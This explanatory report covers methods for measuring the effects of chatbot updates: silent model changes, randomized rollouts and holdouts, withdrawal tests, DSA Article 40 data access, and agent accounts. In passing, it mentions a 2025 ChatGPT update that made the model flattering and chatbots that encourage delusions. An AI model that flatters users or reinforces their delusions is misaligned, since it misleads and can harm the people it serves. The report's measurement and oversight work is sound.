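The September shift was also slight. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about how men and women would vote by saying that accurate prediction was impossible. After it, the model apologised that it couldn't predict the result. A monitor can detect a change like this even if no user would notice it or be affected by it.

Cen and colleagues queried the models through programming interfaces (APIs) because chatbot apps limited the number of questions and personalised their answers. Apps can behave differently because companies add their own instructions and safeguards. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used the ordinary apps, and asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The study found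 three changes in the services.

| Chatbot | Dates | Change in the answers | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days from 18 to 24 September | Comments 16% longer, reforms rated less contested | When asked, it gave a later date for the end of its knowledge |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days from 15 to 21 September | Scores closer to neutral, confidence about half a point lower on a five-point scale | None |
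| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments three to four times as long, confidence about one point lower | One menu option renamed, another gone the next day |

Vasilyev picked the five unusual days for Opus by looking at the results, which exaggerates the contrast. But significant differences remained on 11 of 12 measures in a cruder comparison of all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all the days from then on.

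These changes would mislead an analyst who assumed a single update date. Sonnet's answers returned to normal on 22 September and changed again the next day. Mistral moved accounts to its new system in phases from 14 September, so other users probably got it on other days. A company therefore needs to record which version answered each message, and outsiders need to test several accounts.

Testing the old and new models on the same prompts can help a company interpret its user logs, although it can't show whether users changed. Before an update, the company could collect both models' replies to prompts that invite flattery and run its flattery classifier on them. If the classifier flags more of the new model's replies but human readers find them no more flattering, the classifier is probably reacting to the new model's style.

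### Choosing who waits

Unlike outsiders, a developer can decide at random who gets an update first. Suppose it divides all accounts into four random groups and updates one group each Monday. At the end of the third week, three groups have had the update for one, two and three weeks, and the fourth hasn't had it. The same news and advertising reached all four groups, so differences between them show how the effect grows with exposure. Change.org's staggered release gave researchers a similar comparison, but the company didn't choose at random which country would wait.

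This comparison ends when the last group gets the update, so measuring slower effects requires a holdout. On a service with 100 million users, a 1% holdout contains a million people. If 2% of users have a flagged chat in a given month, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.04 percentage points, or 2% of the usual rate. On a service with a million users, a 1% holdout would contain only 10,000 people and could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 points, so the company would need to hold back a larger share to detect smaller differences.

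A holdout group that skips ten updates in a row can reveal their combined effect, even if each update's effect is too small to detect separately, but it can't show which update was responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of successive changes as an open problem. A company could randomise the order in which users receive each release over a few weeks, and keep a separate long-term holdout group to measure the combined effect.

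The random draw should include people who seldom log in. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many highly active users and can miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

The company should choose its main outcomes and alarm rule before the release, and ideally share them with someone outside the company. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how teams can game a measure. If people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises 7-day activity without necessarily raising 60-day activity. At least one outcome should therefore be something no team is trying to raise.

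The system should measure some outcomes outside the product. The company could pay a university to survey random members of both groups, before the update and three months later, about how often they see their friends or what they think about a political issue. With 5,000 answers from each group and a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, the survey could reliably detect a difference of 1.4 points between the groups' averages.

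Surveys can mislead if the update affects who replies. If a warmer chatbot makes lonely people more willing to answer the survey, the updated group will look lonelier even if nobody has become lonelier. Different response rates in the two groups would be a warning sign, but equal rates wouldn't rule out the problem.

### Taking the update away again

Withdrawing an update provides a second test, because an effect that depends on the new version should disappear with it. The test is more informative if the company has a holdout group that never received the update, as in this invented example of flagged chats.

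| | Before | With the update | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated users | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Holdout | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The update raised the rate by 0.5 points, and withdrawing it removed only 0.2 of that. Without the holdout, an analyst would see a rise of 0.6 points and a fall of 0.2, and might wrongly conclude that something else had caused most of the rise. A reversal is good evidence that the update was the cause, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, because influence can outlast its source, as it did on X.

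The test is even weaker when exposure is short. In April 2025, most users had the unmodified flattering version of ChatGPT for three days at most. With the daily noise assumed in the earlier thirty-day example, comparing those three days with the previous thirty could reliably detect only a change of about 5% or more. Suppose the update would eventually have raised use by 20%, and took a month to produce half that rise, which is the time Sigerson and colleagues' experts estimate for changes to social media rankings. After three days, use would have risen by about 1.3%.

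Withdrawing an update from users in random order would give a better comparison. But if a company is withdrawing it because it may be harmful, delaying the withdrawal for some would be hard to justify.

### Whether holdouts are fair

Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old version, and the people who use it miss any improvements. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms usually reserve long-term holdouts for their most important changes. Even so, the experts agreed that some long experiments are often worth these drawbacks, because a company can't otherwise check its predictions of long-term effects.

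The objection that a holdout is an experiment on people who weren't asked applies at least as strongly to updating everyone at once. People in the holdout keep the version they had, while everyone else gets a new one whose long-term effects nobody has measured.

The case for a holdout is much weaker when the update protects people. In Facebook's two-year clickbait test, the group without the quality rules had a worse feed throughout. Keeping people on a chatbot that was known to encourage delusions would be far harder to defend. Safety fixes should reach the holdout immediately, even though the company then can't use it to measure their effects.

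A company could tell users that it runs holdouts and let them opt out, which is fairer but can affect the results. Someone who learns that they are missing a better model may use the old one less out of annoyance, making the new model look more engaging than it is. Others would be pleased to wait, as many people attached to GPT-4o would have been in August 2025. If the people who opt out differ from those who stay, the analyst should still compare everyone by their original group. This dilutes the measured effect but keeps the comparison random.

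### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't set up a holdout and rarely have a company's logs. They can use public collections of conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations with several models.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. A donated history can include the same person's chats from before and after an update, which are hard to link in WildChat. But donors may delete embarrassing chats first, and researchers who recruit current users will miss people who left because of the update.

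European law should soon give researchers more access to data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Act on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

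*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data from companies. They can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, but this is of limited use here because most chatbot conversations are private. They can also apply to a national regulator for vetting, and the regulator can then request restricted data on their behalf. The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force*.

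Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' histories of what they saw and how they engaged with it, the results of A/B tests, and changelogs. With all three, a researcher could date each update, follow the same people through it, and check the estimated change in their behaviour against an experiment. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on elections and mental well-being. Commercial interests don't automatically entitle a company to refuse, but it can object that the data don't exist, for example because it never ran a holdout.

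It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million European search users, while many conversations involve no web search. They argue that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data on searches for election news but not on the personal conversations where influence may matter most.

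### Keeping enough history without keeping everything

Calibrating an alarm on past dates can require years of records, but keeping years of conversations about people's health, politics and marriages is a serious privacy risk. Anthropic, for example, keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time.

Users can also distort the record by deleting chats. Suppose 2% of each month's chats should be flagged, and each month users delete 5% of the remaining chats in that group but none of the others. After a year, 54% of the first month's flaggable chats are left. An analyst who labels the stored chats at that point will find a rate of about 1.1% for the oldest month and 2% for the newest, an apparent rise of more than 80% even though the true rate stayed the same.

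A company can avoid this by labelling chats soon after they happen and keeping only the counts, but then it can't apply a better classifier to the old conversations. When it changes classifiers, it should run both on the same chats for a while. If the old one flags 2.0% and the new one 2.5%, multiplying earlier rates by 1.25 makes them roughly comparable, although the ratio may have been different when people asked about other things. A small sample of full conversations, kept for longer with users' consent, would provide a check. For research under Article 40, regulators can require vetted researchers to work with sensitive data inside a secure system.

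Randomly assigning users to receive an update or stay in a holdout group reduces the need for historical data. The company can compare monthly counts between the two groups, so it doesn't need three years of conversations to estimate ordinary variation.

### When some of the users are software

Another growing problem is that AI agents can post, click and send messages through accounts that look human. If agents grow from 5% to 15% of accounts around an update, average behaviour may shift even if no person behaves differently. An A/B test removes this problem only if the aim is to measure the effect on all accounts, whether people or agents run them.

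*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the effect of a change on people alone. The analyst doesn't need to know which accounts are human, only the probability that each one is. The analyst sorts accounts into groups that differ in their average probability of being human and their exposure to the change, then estimates how the effect varies with the share of humans.

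In a simplified example, suppose a change raises activity by 0.5 among people and lowers it by 0.4 among agents. The average effect is then −0.13 in a group that is 30% human and +0.23 in a group that is 70% human. The effect rises by 0.09 for each extra ten percentage points of humans, so extrapolating to 100% gives 0.23 + 0.27 = 0.50, the effect on people. The full method also models how accounts influence one another over time.

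Overman and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half playing people and half playing bots. The change they introduced was a story, shown to users, about a couple who had met through the site. On average, the story led users playing people to reply to or like 0.505 more posts and those playing bots 0.418 fewer, so the overall effect was only 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates close to zero, while the new method's estimates for people were off by an average of 0.037 in its best-documented setting.

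The "people" were also played by a language model, instructed to be optimistic and easily inspired by success stories, so the test shows that the calculation can work but not how real people would respond. The method requires random assignment, so it can't correct a simple before-and-after comparison. It also requires reliable probabilities that each account is human. In the simulation, the average of these probabilities always matched the true share of humans, but a company couldn't be sure of that match, especially if the update made its agents write more like people. The method also treats each account as always a person or always an agent, which doesn't fit someone who writes some messages and has an assistant write the rest.
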